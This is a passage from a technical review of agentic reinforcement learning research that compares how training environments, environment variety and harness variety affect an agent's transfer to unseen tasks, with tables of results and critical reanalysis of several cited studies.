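| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Agents trained in ScienceWorld or Sokoban, which combine long states with long rollouts, kept more of their other skills. WebShop's pages are just as long, but the agent mostly has to go through products until one matches. ALFWorld's tasks take more planning, but its states are about half as long as those in the other environments.

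### How the ranking score works

To compare training environments, Liu and colleagues rank the agents on each test environment, leaving out the agent that trained there. The best agent gets a 1, and success rates less than half a point apart count as ties. A training environment's score is the sum of its agent's ranks, so lower is better. The table shows the success rates of agents that started from V2, with ranks in brackets.

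| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 (1) | 35.8 (1) | 12.0 (1) | | 3 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 (1) | 34.0 (2) | | 13.0 (2) | 5 |
| WebShop | 17.0 (2) | | 9.0 (3) | 13.8 (1) | 6 |
| ALFWorld | | 30.5 (3) | 9.8 (2) | 10.0 (3) | 8 |

Ranks have one clear advantage over average losses. Agents aren't tested on the environment they were trained in, so no two take the same set of tests, and their average losses can mislead. Among agents that started from V1 (the policy without the supervised stage), the one trained in Sokoban had the largest average loss. But it was also the only one tested on both ALFWorld and WebShop, where V1's scores had the most room to fall.

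However, ranks don't show the size of each difference. From V1, the Sokoban agent beat the WebShop agent in ALFWorld by 9.7 points, and from V2, the ALFWorld agent beat the WebShop agent in Sokoban by 0.8 points, but both differences count as one rank.

The order also depends on the initial policy. From V1 alone, ALFWorld and Sokoban tie for first place with a score of 2 each, against WebShop's 4. When Liu and colleagues add the V1 and V2 scores together, Sokoban gets 7 and the other two get 10 each. The V2 ranks in that sum include the ScienceWorld agent, which isn't part of the combined comparison. Without it, the scores would be 6 for Sokoban, 8 for ALFWorld and 9 for WebShop, putting ALFWorld second instead of joint last.

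### Longer training

A simpler explanation for V2's order is that the ALFWorld agent may have lost more elsewhere because it had changed more. Training raised its in-domain score by 60.6 points, compared with 20.2 for the ScienceWorld agent. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agents for 300 steps instead of 150, and the ScienceWorld agent for 240. The table gives the results from V2, with the ordinary ALFWorld and WebShop agents for comparison.

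| Training | In-domain gain | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 150 steps | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 |
| Sokoban, 300 steps | +68.4 | 17.5 | 36.9 | | 9.7 |
| ScienceWorld, 150 steps | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | |
| ScienceWorld, 240 steps | +41.8 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 11.8 | |
| ALFWorld, 150 steps | +60.6 | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop, 150 steps | +28.7 | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 |

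The size of the in-domain gain doesn't fully explain how well an agent performs in other environments. After 300 steps, the Sokoban agent had gained more in-domain than the ALFWorld agent but still scored 6.4 points higher in WebShop. The long ScienceWorld run also gained more in-domain than the WebShop run, yet it did better in Sokoban and equally well in ALFWorld.

But further training increased the losses in the other environments. The ScienceWorld agent's average loss grew from 2.2 to 4.0 points as its in-domain gain doubled, and the Sokoban agent's grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points.

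The control also undermines the paper's best-known example. Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that training on Sokoban, a simple grid puzzle, leads to stronger generalisation in ScienceWorld than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. After 150 steps, the Sokoban agent did score higher in ScienceWorld, with 13.0% against the ALFWorld agent's 10.0%. But once the Sokoban agent's in-domain gain had caught up, it scored 9.7%, the lowest of any agent tested there.

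### What four environments can show

Four environments can be put in 24 orders, so a property can easily match the observed order by chance. The rank correlation with robustness, calculated from V2, is 0.4 for state length and 0.6 for rollout length, where 1 would be a perfect match. A random order would match at least as well 38% of the time for state length and 21% of the time for rollout length. Liu and colleagues chose the two properties after seeing the results, and they describe the evidence as "indicative rather than conclusive".

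The rollout measure cannot explain why ALFWorld came last and ScienceWorld first, because the two differ by only 1.5 steps. If a share $p$ of rollouts succeed and the successful ones take $\ell$ steps on average, the average length is

$$L = p\,\ell + (1-p)\times 50$$

V2 succeeded on 21.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 18.0% of ScienceWorld tasks, so its successful rollouts must have averaged about 13.5 and 13.9 steps respectively. Failed rollouts account for more than nine-tenths of the average step count in both environments. The 1.5-step gap between those averages therefore mostly reflects V2's slightly higher failure rate in ScienceWorld. With 128 rollouts per environment, the gap is also smaller than its standard error of about 1.8 steps.

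That leaves state length, on which ALFWorld does differ from the other environments. But the number of characters depends on the harness as well as the task. In the paper's sample Sokoban prompt, the board is a list of 26 entries such as "Wall at (0, 0)", about 390 characters long. An average of 3,114 characters must therefore include the rules and instructions, which are the same at every turn and give the agent nothing new to process. The prompt also lists the board twice, once for the previous turn and once for the current one. A matrix would show the same board in only 36 symbols. By a rough count, using one would cut more than 600 characters and move Sokoban from first to third in richness without changing the puzzle.

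The environment's effect can also depend on the training algorithm. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Sokoban, Minesweeper or the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and tested it in ALFWorld and WebShop. The untrained model scored 30.2% in ALFWorld. Training on Rush Hour raised this to 40.0% with GSPO but lowered it to 18.6% with DAPO, both variants of GRPO. Rush Hour was the best of the three games for ALFWorld with GSPO and the worst with DAPO, although each figure averages three training runs. Training on Sokoban raised the ALFWorld score under all five algorithms tested, to between 31.5% and 38.4%, but its WebShop scores ranged from 17.2% to 23.2%, around the untrained model's 18.8%.

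### Adding irrelevant text to the states

Liu and colleagues also changed one property directly, because a correlation across four environments cannot establish what causes the differences. They added irrelevant text to the states the agent read during training and left the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. In ALFWorld, the added text could describe an object unrelated to the task, such as a greasy mug. In WebShop, it consisted of advertisements, trivial product details and products the agent could not select. In Sokoban, it described things outside the reachable area, such as a broken crate behind a wall.

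The amount of extra text has to be tuned, because too little may have no noticeable effect and too much makes the training tasks hard to learn. The paper describes adding text to a random half of the rollouts, but its table of settings gives that figure only for V2. The runs from V1 used the extra text in every rollout.

The next table averages success rates over the environments each agent did not train in. The second-to-last column gives the relative change in score from ordinary training to training with extra text. The last column gives the share of the drop in success rate under ordinary training that the extra text prevented.

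| Initial policy and training environment | Before training | Ordinary training | With extra text | Relative change | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 | +20% | 33% |
| V1, WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 | +22% | 35% |
| V1, Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 | +30% | 43% |
| V2, ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 | +7% | 17% |
| V2, WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 | +33% | 94% |
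| V2, Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 | +6% | 34% |

For V1, the paper reports relative changes of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, which are larger than those in the table above. The table uses the paper's own formula, which reproduces the printed V2 figures but not the V1 figures. The printed V1 figures match the share of the loss avoided, so the paper seems to use a different denominator for V1 than for V2.

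Every average score in other environments improved, and in-domain losses were small. The in-domain gain changed by between −4.0 and +4.0 points and rose in four of the six cases. Of the 15 individual scores in other environments, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The average improvement was 2.8 points, and four gains of 7 to 10 points account for about four-fifths of the total.

Of the 15 scores, only the ALFWorld score after WebShop training from V2 ended above the initial policy's, rising from 21.9% to 25.8%. The other 14 were still lower than before training, so the method mostly limits losses and rarely produces positive transfer.

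Liu and colleagues say the experiment causally validates the importance of state richness. It shows that adding text can help, but the benefit doesn't match the amount of text added. In ALFWorld, they added 25 sentences per state from V1 and 16 from V2, and the V1 sentences lengthened the average state by more than half. In WebShop, they added one trivial detail and one advertisement to a product page, only a few per cent of an average state. Yet the WebShop agent benefited far more from V2 than the ALFWorld agent did. WebShop's states were also already among the longest, so on this theory it should have had less to gain.

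Alternatively, the variety of the text may matter more than its length. The additions change at random, so an agent that reacts to every unfamiliar detail will earn less reward than one that ignores what it doesn't need. Robotics researchers similarly vary colours and lighting in a simulator so that a robot will cope with the real world. The paper doesn't compare random additions with adding the same paragraph to every state, which would make the states longer but no more varied and could separate the two explanations.

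In two other projects, noise in training did little harm to ordinary performance. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) gradually added imperfections to an agent's training environments as it learned to cope with them. The agent did about as well as before, or slightly better, on standard benchmarks and much better on noisy ones. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) found that training with ambiguous instructions and faulty tool responses also improved results in clean conditions. These experiments mainly test whether an agent can do familiar kinds of work when something goes wrong, which is a smaller change than moving from a household to a shop.

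### CoreCraft and the case for realism

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) give a different account of what makes training carry over. Their environment simulates customer support at an online seller of PC parts. The agent has 23 tools for searching and changing more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, tickets and company policies. Some records are incomplete, and searches can return truncated results without warning. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each answer. A language model checks each answer against its list, and the reward is the share of criteria met.

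The researchers, who work at Surge AI, the environment's developer, used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model. They made one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task, and kept 150 other tasks for testing. A test task counted as passed only if the answer met every criterion.

| Test | Gain in points | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CoreCraft tasks | 11.39 | 25.37 | 36.76 |
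| Toolathlon | 6.8 | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 7.4 | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| BFCL Simple | 2.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL Parallel | 4.5 | 91.0 | 95.5 |

BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model makes the right tool calls, including several at once in its Parallel section. τ²-Bench Retail tests a model in customer-service conversations, and Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 applications.

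All four outside scores rose, in contrast to the losses in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But Mehta and colleagues trained in only one environment, so they cannot show which of its features helped. They leave comparisons with synthetic tasks, simpler grading criteria or fewer records to future work. *Corecraft*, a workshop abstract by Mehta (2026), attributes the transfer to the environment's design principles, but the full paper says only that three properties are "consistent with" the transfer.

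The retail result is also weaker evidence of cross-domain generalisation than its label suggests. CoreCraft and τ²-Bench Retail both ask an agent to look up a retailer's records, apply its policies and respond to a customer's problem. Mehta and colleagues describe the gain as customer-support skills transferring "across different retail contexts". The tools, records and form of interaction differ. τ²-Bench uses conversations, while Surge AI ran its public CoreCraft benchmark as a single conversational turn with up to 1,000 tool steps. These differences make τ²-Bench Retail a new environment under the formal definition, but the purpose of the work hardly changes. The transfer resembles the move from Amazon to eBay, which Liu and colleagues count as in-domain.

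BFCL is less similar in subject, but almost every CoreCraft task involves correct tool calls. Toolathlon provides the best evidence of broader transfer, because its tasks include managing server clusters and grading coursework. The number of Toolathlon tasks that the agent solved in all three test runs rose from 10 to 19, which is more reliable evidence than a single score. Mehta and colleagues say that the gains are broadest in categories with a similar structure to CoreCraft's tasks, but their breakdown by category gives only the trained model's scores, so readers cannot check where the gains occurred.

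Training an agent to use tools can help it on some related tasks and hurt it on others. In *Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use*, an experiment by the data company Toloka, training on simulated business tasks raised a small agent's scores on the airline and retail sections of τ³-Bench, a related benchmark, by 6 to 11 points. Its telecom score fell because training had taught it to try to call tools that belonged to the customer in that section. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so neither change can be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

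CoreCraft's gains and Liu and colleagues' rankings do not directly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues argue that realism doesn't explain which of their four environments best preserves other skills, while Mehta and colleagues show that training in one realistic environment can improve performance elsewhere. The two studies also mean different things by realism. ALFWorld has a realistic subject, but its tidy states and short commands are not much like incomplete company records. CoreCraft probably has rich states and demanding plans as well, so Liu and colleagues' account could explain its results equally well. The models also differ in size, with 8 billion parameters in one study and 357 billion in the other.

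Results from synthetic environments suggest that gains of this kind do not require expert-designed tasks. *Agent World Model* reports improvements on outside benchmarks after training in environments that a language model built from little more than 100 website names. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used machine-generated environments in one stage of training and raised the model's τ²-Bench Retail score from 74.0% to 83.8%, a larger gain than CoreCraft's. But the model had already seen examples modelled on τ²-Bench during supervised fine-tuning, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar work.

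A more reliable reward may also help, and expert grading criteria are one way to improve reliability. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, examined a large collection of synthetic environments for command-line agents and found defects in more than 60%, including checks that accepted wrong solutions. They removed the defective environments, along with any that GPT-5.4 failed to solve in two attempts, and added a penalty for repetitive behaviour. With fewer than 30% of the original environments, reinforcement learning produced gains 106% larger on one command-line benchmark and 30% larger on another, averaged across several models. Both benchmarks test the same broad kind of work as the training, so they don't show whether a more reliable reward also helps an agent in a shop or a laboratory.

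## Training on many environments

In theory, training an agent in many environments should weaken shortcuts, because a habit that depends on one environment's quirks earns little reward in the others. The evidence is harder to interpret, since projects that add environments often also add tasks, training time or expert examples.

### Why variety should help

Zhang and colleagues provide a notation that makes the argument precise. Training draws an environment $E$ from a distribution $p(E)$, then a task $x$ from that environment's own distribution of tasks, $p(x \mid E)$. The agent's policy $\pi$ then produces a rollout $\tau$ with reward $R(\tau)$. An agent trained on many environments maximises

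$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid E, x, \pi)}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

With only one environment, the outermost average has a single term, and the objective is just the average reward over that environment's tasks.

In the earlier text-game example, the list policy completes 90% of tasks where a list of commands is displayed and none elsewhere, while the rule policy completes 90% everywhere. If a share $q$ of the training environments display a list, the list policy's average reward is $0.9q$. When training uses a single game with a list, $q$ is 1 and both policies earn 0.9. If one environment in ten has a list, the list policy earns 0.09 and the rule policy still earns 0.9.

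Adding tasks to the original game would not separate them. Ten times as many instructions would broaden $p(x \mid E)$, but the list would still appear at every turn, so $q$ would still be 1. Zhang and colleagues call adding tasks within an environment "task scaling" and adding environments with new rules "environment scaling". They argue in a position paper that agents need environment scaling to cope with unfamiliar rules.

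Training in several environments can also limit forgetting. In the earlier two-parameter example, training in one environment lowered the score in the other. If the agent trains in both, the average of the two gradients, (3, 1) and (−1, 1), is (1, 1). A step of the same size then raises the first score by 0.04 instead of 0.10 and leaves the other unchanged. This protects only the agent's scores in the training environments.

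The argument has two weak points. First, an agent can often tell from the prompt which environment it is in, so it could follow the list where there is one and use the rules elsewhere. That mixed policy would earn 0.9 in every training environment and still depend on the list in some of them. GRPO doesn't discourage this, because it compares rollouts of the same task, and in a game with a list, following the list still earns more than a clumsy attempt to use the rules. Only updates from other environments can weaken the habit, and only if they happen to change the same behaviour. Second, the argument doesn't establish how many environments are enough. An agent trained on five may learn a separate habit for each, though a general method is presumably easier to learn with thousands.

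Variety also cannot remove a shortcut that works in every training environment. If one program generates all the environments, they may share a prompt format, a style of tool description or a typical task length. For any feature that all the environments share, such as the harness, $q$ is 1 however many environments there are.

### From one environment to five

Xi and colleagues trained their 7B model on one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The second environment added almost no transfer to the three unseen environments.

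The agents kept most of what they had learned first. After the second round, scores in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training on SearchQA. In the second environment, sequential training matched or exceeded single-environment training in only five of the 20 cases in Xi and colleagues' results table, and scored 2.3 points lower on average, although they also say that it matches or exceeds single-environment training there. For example, training on BabyAI brought the original model to 88.8, but brought an agent already trained in ALFWorld to only 75.6.

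The order of training affected scores in unseen environments more than the number of environments did. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. In ALFWorld the scores were 24.1 and 14.1, both below the untrained model's 26.6. The agent trained in the reverse order did better in WebShop, scoring 44.4 against 33.7.

Xi and colleagues suggest that training on BabyAI and then SearchQA works as an easy-to-hard curriculum, since BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA is strict. WebShop and BabyAI have graded rewards and lenient command checking, while the other three environments reward only complete success and check commands strictly. To test the idea against their other results, the table compares the two training orders for each pairing of a lenient environment with a strict one. Each score is an average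 over the three environments the agent did not train in, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Lenient and strict environment | Lenient first | Strict first |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, SearchQA | 47.1 | 43.8 |
| WebShop, TextCraft | 48.4 | 43.8 |
| WebShop, ALFWorld | 51.4 | 39.0 |
| BabyAI, SearchQA | 32.8 | 27.8 |
| BabyAI, TextCraft | 26.9 | 26.4 |
| BabyAI, ALFWorld | 28.2 | 31.1 |

Starting with the lenient environment worked better in five of the six pairs. If order made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Each order also had only one training run. Most of the large gap in the third row comes from one test, BabyAI, where the scores were 76.3 and 49.7.

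Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or in a random mixture. The two methods ended with similar scores, although long sequences caused more noticeable forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. One model can therefore learn all five environments without losing much performance in any of them. But because the agents trained in all five, these results are all in-domain and cannot show whether the mixture helps in other environments.

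More varied tasks within one environment may also improve performance in another, contrary to a strict reading of the argument for environment scaling. In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a program take random actions in ScienceWorld and record its observations. They then trained Qwen3-4B to reach the recorded situations, rewarding it when its observation exactly matched the target. Random actions produce goals that no task designer would think of, and they were a better source of targets than exploration by a language model.

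Lei and colleagues next trained the agent by reinforcement learning in ALFWorld. Its success rate averaged 89.4%, compared with 86.9% for an agent that had first practised ordinary ScienceWorld tasks for the same number of steps, and 86.1% for one with no ScienceWorld training. These percentages correspond to 245, 238 and 236 of 274 test tasks, so the differences are small. Because all three agents trained in ALFWorld before the test, the experiment measures how well ScienceWorld training prepares an agent to learn ALFWorld. Such preparation is easier to achieve than transfer without further training.

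### Nearly 2,000 environments

*Agent-World* used far more than five environments. Its researchers collected themes from specifications of real MCP servers, documentation for other tools, and product requirement documents from industry. For each theme, a language-model agent searched the web for relevant data, organised it into a database, and expanded the database over several rounds. A coding agent then wrote tools to read and change the data, along with tests for each tool. The researchers kept a tool if it compiled and passed more than half of its tests. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

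They generated tasks in two ways. One method builds a graph of an environment's tools, with stronger links where one tool needs another's output, and takes a random walk through it. A program runs the resulting sequence of tool calls, and a language model writes a request that the sequence would satisfy. In the other method, a language model writes a harder request and a Python program that solves it, with loops and conditions that a simple sequence cannot express. For both methods, they discarded tasks that a test agent could not solve at least twice in five attempts.

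To measure the effect of scale, the researchers trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them on parts of three outside benchmarks: database tasks from MCPMark, web search and multi-turn tool use from BFCL, and airline customer service from τ²-Bench. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest improvements came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, with a smaller gain from 500 to 1,978.

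Half of the overall gain came from the web-search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The database score rose from 4.8% to 19.9%, and scores on the other two tests rose less.

The curve doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because *Agent-World* reports the number of environments at each point but not whether the number of tasks or the amount of training stayed the same. If each environment contributed a similar number of tasks, the largest training set had almost 200 times as many tasks as the set with ten environments. The main *Agent-World* models trained on about 5,000 reinforcement-learning tasks. A fair test could spread 5,000 tasks over either 10 environments (500 tasks each) or 1,978 (two or three each), with the same number of rollouts and updates.

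Imitation may also account for part of the rise. Before reinforcement learning, the main models learned to imitate 40,000 rollouts from a stronger model. The original Qwen3-8B averages 18.4% on the four tests (4.8%, 7.0%, 35.4% and 26.5%), which matches the curve's starting value, so the curve appears to start from a model with neither stage of training. If the later points include the imitation stage, the 20-point gain combines the effects of both stages.

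The test domains are also fairly close to the training environments. MCPMark tests agents on real MCP servers, which were also the source of some training themes. Every training environment consists of a database and tools for using it, so the MCPMark database tasks should be especially familiar. In the main results, the 8-billion-parameter agent gained 14.3 points on those tasks but an average of only 4.5 on MCPMark's other four servers, with no gain on the one that controls a web browser. Despite the varied training, it also lost 6.9 points on a group of single-turn function-calling tests in BFCL.

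*Agent-World* reports that the same agent improved on software engineering and command-line work, which are farther from its training environments. These gains suggest broader transfer, but they too include the effect of imitating a stronger model.

The project also looked for a trained agent's weaknesses by testing it on new tasks from five environments in each of 20 categories. Another language model diagnosed the failures, and the project generated more training tasks for the environments where the agent was weakest. Two rounds of this raised the 14-billion-parameter agent's average on BFCL from 52.4% to 55.8% and its MCPMark database score from 29.5% to 38.1%. These gains are relative to the agent before the extra rounds, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing tasks carefully from that of more training.

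Chang and colleagues' Rufus-Air project gives a somewhat cleaner before-and-after comparison. Its general-agent stage began with 10,000 tasks from 1,000 synthetic environments. The researchers removed tasks that the model always or never solved, since these give no training signal under GRPO. They also removed tasks that seemed to have no valid solution, which left about 2,000. Reinforcement learning on these raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, from 35.0% to 42.8%. Scores in maths, science questions, programming and instruction following rose by 0.5 to 3.0 points.

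These figures compare the model immediately before and after the stage, so earlier imitation training cannot explain the gains, though it may have made them easier to achieve. But Chang and colleagues did not try the same stage with fewer environments, so its success doesn't show that 1,000 were necessary. Training in stages also risks losing earlier gains. A later stage on coding raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, from 65.6% to 67.8%. After two more stages, on web search and human preferences, the score had fallen back to 65.6%.

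### Measuring distance with generated tasks

Benchmarks can resemble the training tasks in ways that are hard to measure, even when their names differ. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, make the distance between training and test tasks easier to describe by building each environment around a known mathematical problem. They choose a family of problems, such as stock planning, draw the numbers at random and compute the best solution. A language model then turns the problem into a realistic scenario with its own setting and vocabulary, a database and at least ten tools. The rules and the reward come from the mathematical problem.

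In one environment, the agent manages a hardware warehouse for six days. It orders motors, encoders and cooling units, but one truck can bring only six items a day. The displayed demand forecasts may be wrong, but the agent can use a tool to reveal a product's true demand. Unsold stock carries over to the next day, and running out costs money, so a poor early order affects later choices.

The reward compares the agent's result $u$ with two reference values:

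$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{u-u_0}{u^*-u_0}\right)$$

Here $u_0$ is the result of a simple default policy and $u^*$ is the best possible result with full information. In the optimisation problems, the default takes the displayed figures as correct, divides any shared budget evenly over time and never checks hidden information. In the warehouse, the default earns 22.74 and the optimum is 45.01, so an agent that earns 40 scores (40 − 22.74)/(45.01 − 22.74), or 0.78. Results below the default count as 0. Scores therefore measure improvement over the default, not success rates. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the default, and a gain of 0.5 is half the distance from the default to the optimum.

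Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with GRPO on 2,200 environments from three families: stock planning, vehicle routing and negotiation. They then tested it on 100 new environments from each of these families and from eight others. The table shows the average score within each group.

| Test families | Difference from training | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock planning, routing, negotiation | New environments from the trained families | 0.21 | 0.78 | +0.56 |
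| Knapsack, linear and quadratic programming | New optimisation problems | 0.14 | 0.77 | +0.63 |
| Sequential stopping and search | A different kind of decision | 0.33 | 0.57 | +0.24 |
| Facility location and two scheduling problems | A limit on checking hidden information | 0.43 | 0.60 | +0.16 |

(In a knapsack problem, the agent chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within its limits. In sequential stopping, it sees options one at a time and cannot return to one it has passed up.)

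The agent improved as much on new optimisation problems as on the families it was trained on, probably because it had mainly learned to manage a long task. When the researchers gave the original model five of the problems in writing, with all the numbers, it scored 0.96. When it had to act through tools, it scored 0.23 with the numbers revealed at the start and 0.20 when it had to find them itself. After training, it scored 0.99, 0.88 and 0.82 in the same three conditions. In one knapsack task, the original model planned each period separately and spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three of seven periods. The trained model planned all the periods together and found the best solution.

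The smaller gains in the last two groups suggest that transfer weakens with distance from the training environments. The original model scored higher in those groups, leaving less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Training closed 72% and 73% of the gap between the original score and 1 in the first two groups, but only 36% and 29% in the last two.

Some of that gap may be impossible to close. In sequential stopping, the optimum is the best option in hindsight, which no strategy can reliably find in advance. In facility location, the agent can check only 60% of the items but is scored against a solution that uses full information. A score of 0.6 might therefore be close to the best achievable in one family and mediocre in another. Comparing agents with the best strategy available under the same limits would better measure how transfer changes with distance.

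Gains also vary widely within groups. Training raised the score by 0.42 in sequential stopping but by only 0.07 in sequential search, where the agent pays to inspect each option. All the results come from one training run. The environments also share a general design, with tools for viewing options, revealing hidden values, making decisions and advancing time, so the agent faces new mathematical problems through a familiar kind of interface.

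### Outside the generated environments

Shen and colleagues also tested the agent on three outside benchmarks. On ten interactive parts of BFCL, its average rose from 61.3% to 64.1%, with eight parts improving and two unchanged. Its trip-planning score on TravelBench rose from 0.700 to 0.794, although that test had only 20 tasks.

The largest gain was on E-Commerce Bench, in which an agent runs online shops for a simulated year. Averaged over five runs, the final balance was 54,294 for the original model and 182,844 for the trained one. The original model went bankrupt in one run. If that run ended with nothing, excluding it would raise the original model's average to only about 68,000. The trained agent's runs each took more than 1,100 turns, against an average of 60 in the generated environments, so it could apply what it had learned to much longer tasks. But running a shop has much in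 common with stock planning and negotiation, and many of the same researchers built the benchmark.

They also trained the same model on 2,200 tasks from EnvScaler, another team's collection of synthetic environments, with the same algorithm and number of updates. The next table compares the two training runs.

| Benchmark | Before training | EnvScaler | Shen and colleagues' environments |
|---|---|---|---|
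| BFCL, ten parts (%) | 61.3 | 58.6 | 64.1 |
| TravelBench, plan score | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| E-Commerce Bench, final balance | 54,294 | 52,661 | 182,844 |

EnvScaler training improved travel planning but lowered the BFCL average. In its developers' own experiments, combining imitation and reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-8B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 28.9% to 41.9%. Shen and colleagues suggest that gains from a weak starting model do not necessarily carry over to a stronger one. *Agent-World*'s curve also starts from Qwen3-8B, so the same caution applies to it.

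Whether EnvScaler or Shen and colleagues used the more varied training set depends on what counts as an environment. EnvScaler's tasks came from 51 program skeletons, each with its own rules and tools. Shen and colleagues used only three mathematical families, yet their set transferred better. However, each of their 2,200 environments had its own scenario, database and tool descriptions, so their agent trained on far more varied names and interfaces. EnvScaler's reward is also different, because it is the share of checks written by a language model that the final state passes, while Shen and colleagues' reward comes from a solved problem. Shen and colleagues never varied the number of families, so the comparison cannot show whether the better transfer came from the more varied interfaces, the more reliable reward or the mathematical problems themselves.

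## The same task through a different harness

An agent trained in thousands of environments may still have used the same harness in all of them. It can then learn to depend on that harness's tool names or its way of shortening the history, much as agents may depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions or on the command names that Gu and colleagues replaced.

Changing the harness does not change the goal, the starting files or the test of success. Suppose an agent has to correct a total in a spreadsheet. In one harness, it calls a tool named "execute_bash", reads the raw output and can look back over everything it has done. In another, the same tool has a meaningless name, server details surround the output, and a summary replaces all but the last few turns. An agent trained only in the first harness may call the tool by its old name in the second, or lose track of which cells it has changed.

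Some harnesses are harder to use than others, so an agent can score much lower in a new harness than in the one it was trained in and still do better than the initial policy in both. A lower score in the new harness therefore doesn't prove that training failed to carry over.

### Harness overfitting

The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three forms of overfitting to a harness. In format overfitting, the model depends on one way of writing tool calls, and more of its commands fail when the format changes. In context-structure overfitting, it depends on the order in which the harness assembles the history. In control-flow overfitting, it relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans badly without those prompts. The report gives no figures for how common each form is.

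Its remedy is to vary the harness during reinforcement learning. The harnesses differ in whether they expect structured function calls or commands in code blocks or tags, and in whether they keep the full history, cut it or summarise it. They include a simple research harness and commercial or widely used ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the personal-assistant harness OpenClaw. The team argues that the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in useful ways.

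Two experiments measured how much of a gain carries over to a different harness. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on office-style computer tasks through a simple loop with five kinds of tool. Its score rose by 18.2 points in that loop, from 41.7 to 59.9, and by 5.2 points in OpenClaw, which it had not trained in. In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the same model through a light harness called ZeroClaw, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It gained 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex.

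In both experiments, the gain in an unfamiliar harness was about 30% of the gain in the familiar one. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the average gain in an unfamiliar environment was 7–8% of the gain in the familiar one. Agents seem to keep much more of their gain in a new harness than in a new environment, though this comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

Developers who control the harness may prefer to accept the agent's dependence on it. For the models in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside included recordings from several harnesses in supervised fine-tuning but ran reinforcement learning only through the harness its customers use. This makes sense if the agent will never work in another harness, but it also makes the agent sensitive to small mismatches. Poolside warns that a missing newline or a trailing space in the deployed prompt template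 can significantly reduce performance.

### Choosing 18 harnesses from 243

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of variety more systematically. They divided the harness into five components and had a language model write two alternative versions of each.

| Component | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
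|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules within a product description | The same rules within a story |
| Tool interface | Ordinary names | Related names, plus decoy tools that do nothing | Meaningless names, plus decoys |
| Observation | Raw output | Output with server details | Output with tagged details such as run time |
| Context management | Full history | A summary and the last five turns | A summary in a separate file and the last three turns |
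| Workflow | No fixed procedure | Plan before acting | Plan, then check progress every three steps |

Five components with three versions each give 243 possible harnesses. With a fixed training budget, using all of them would leave little practice in each, so Bai and colleagues chose a small, balanced set.

As a smaller example of this balance, suppose a harness has only three components with two versions each, which makes eight possible harnesses. The following four form a balanced set.

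| Harness | Prompt | Tool names | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | Ordinary | Full |
| B | Plain | Meaningless | Summary |
| C | Story | Ordinary | Summary |
| D | Story | Meaningless | Full |

Each version appears twice, and each pair of versions from two different columns appears exactly once. For example, a plain prompt appears once with ordinary tool names and once with meaningless ones.

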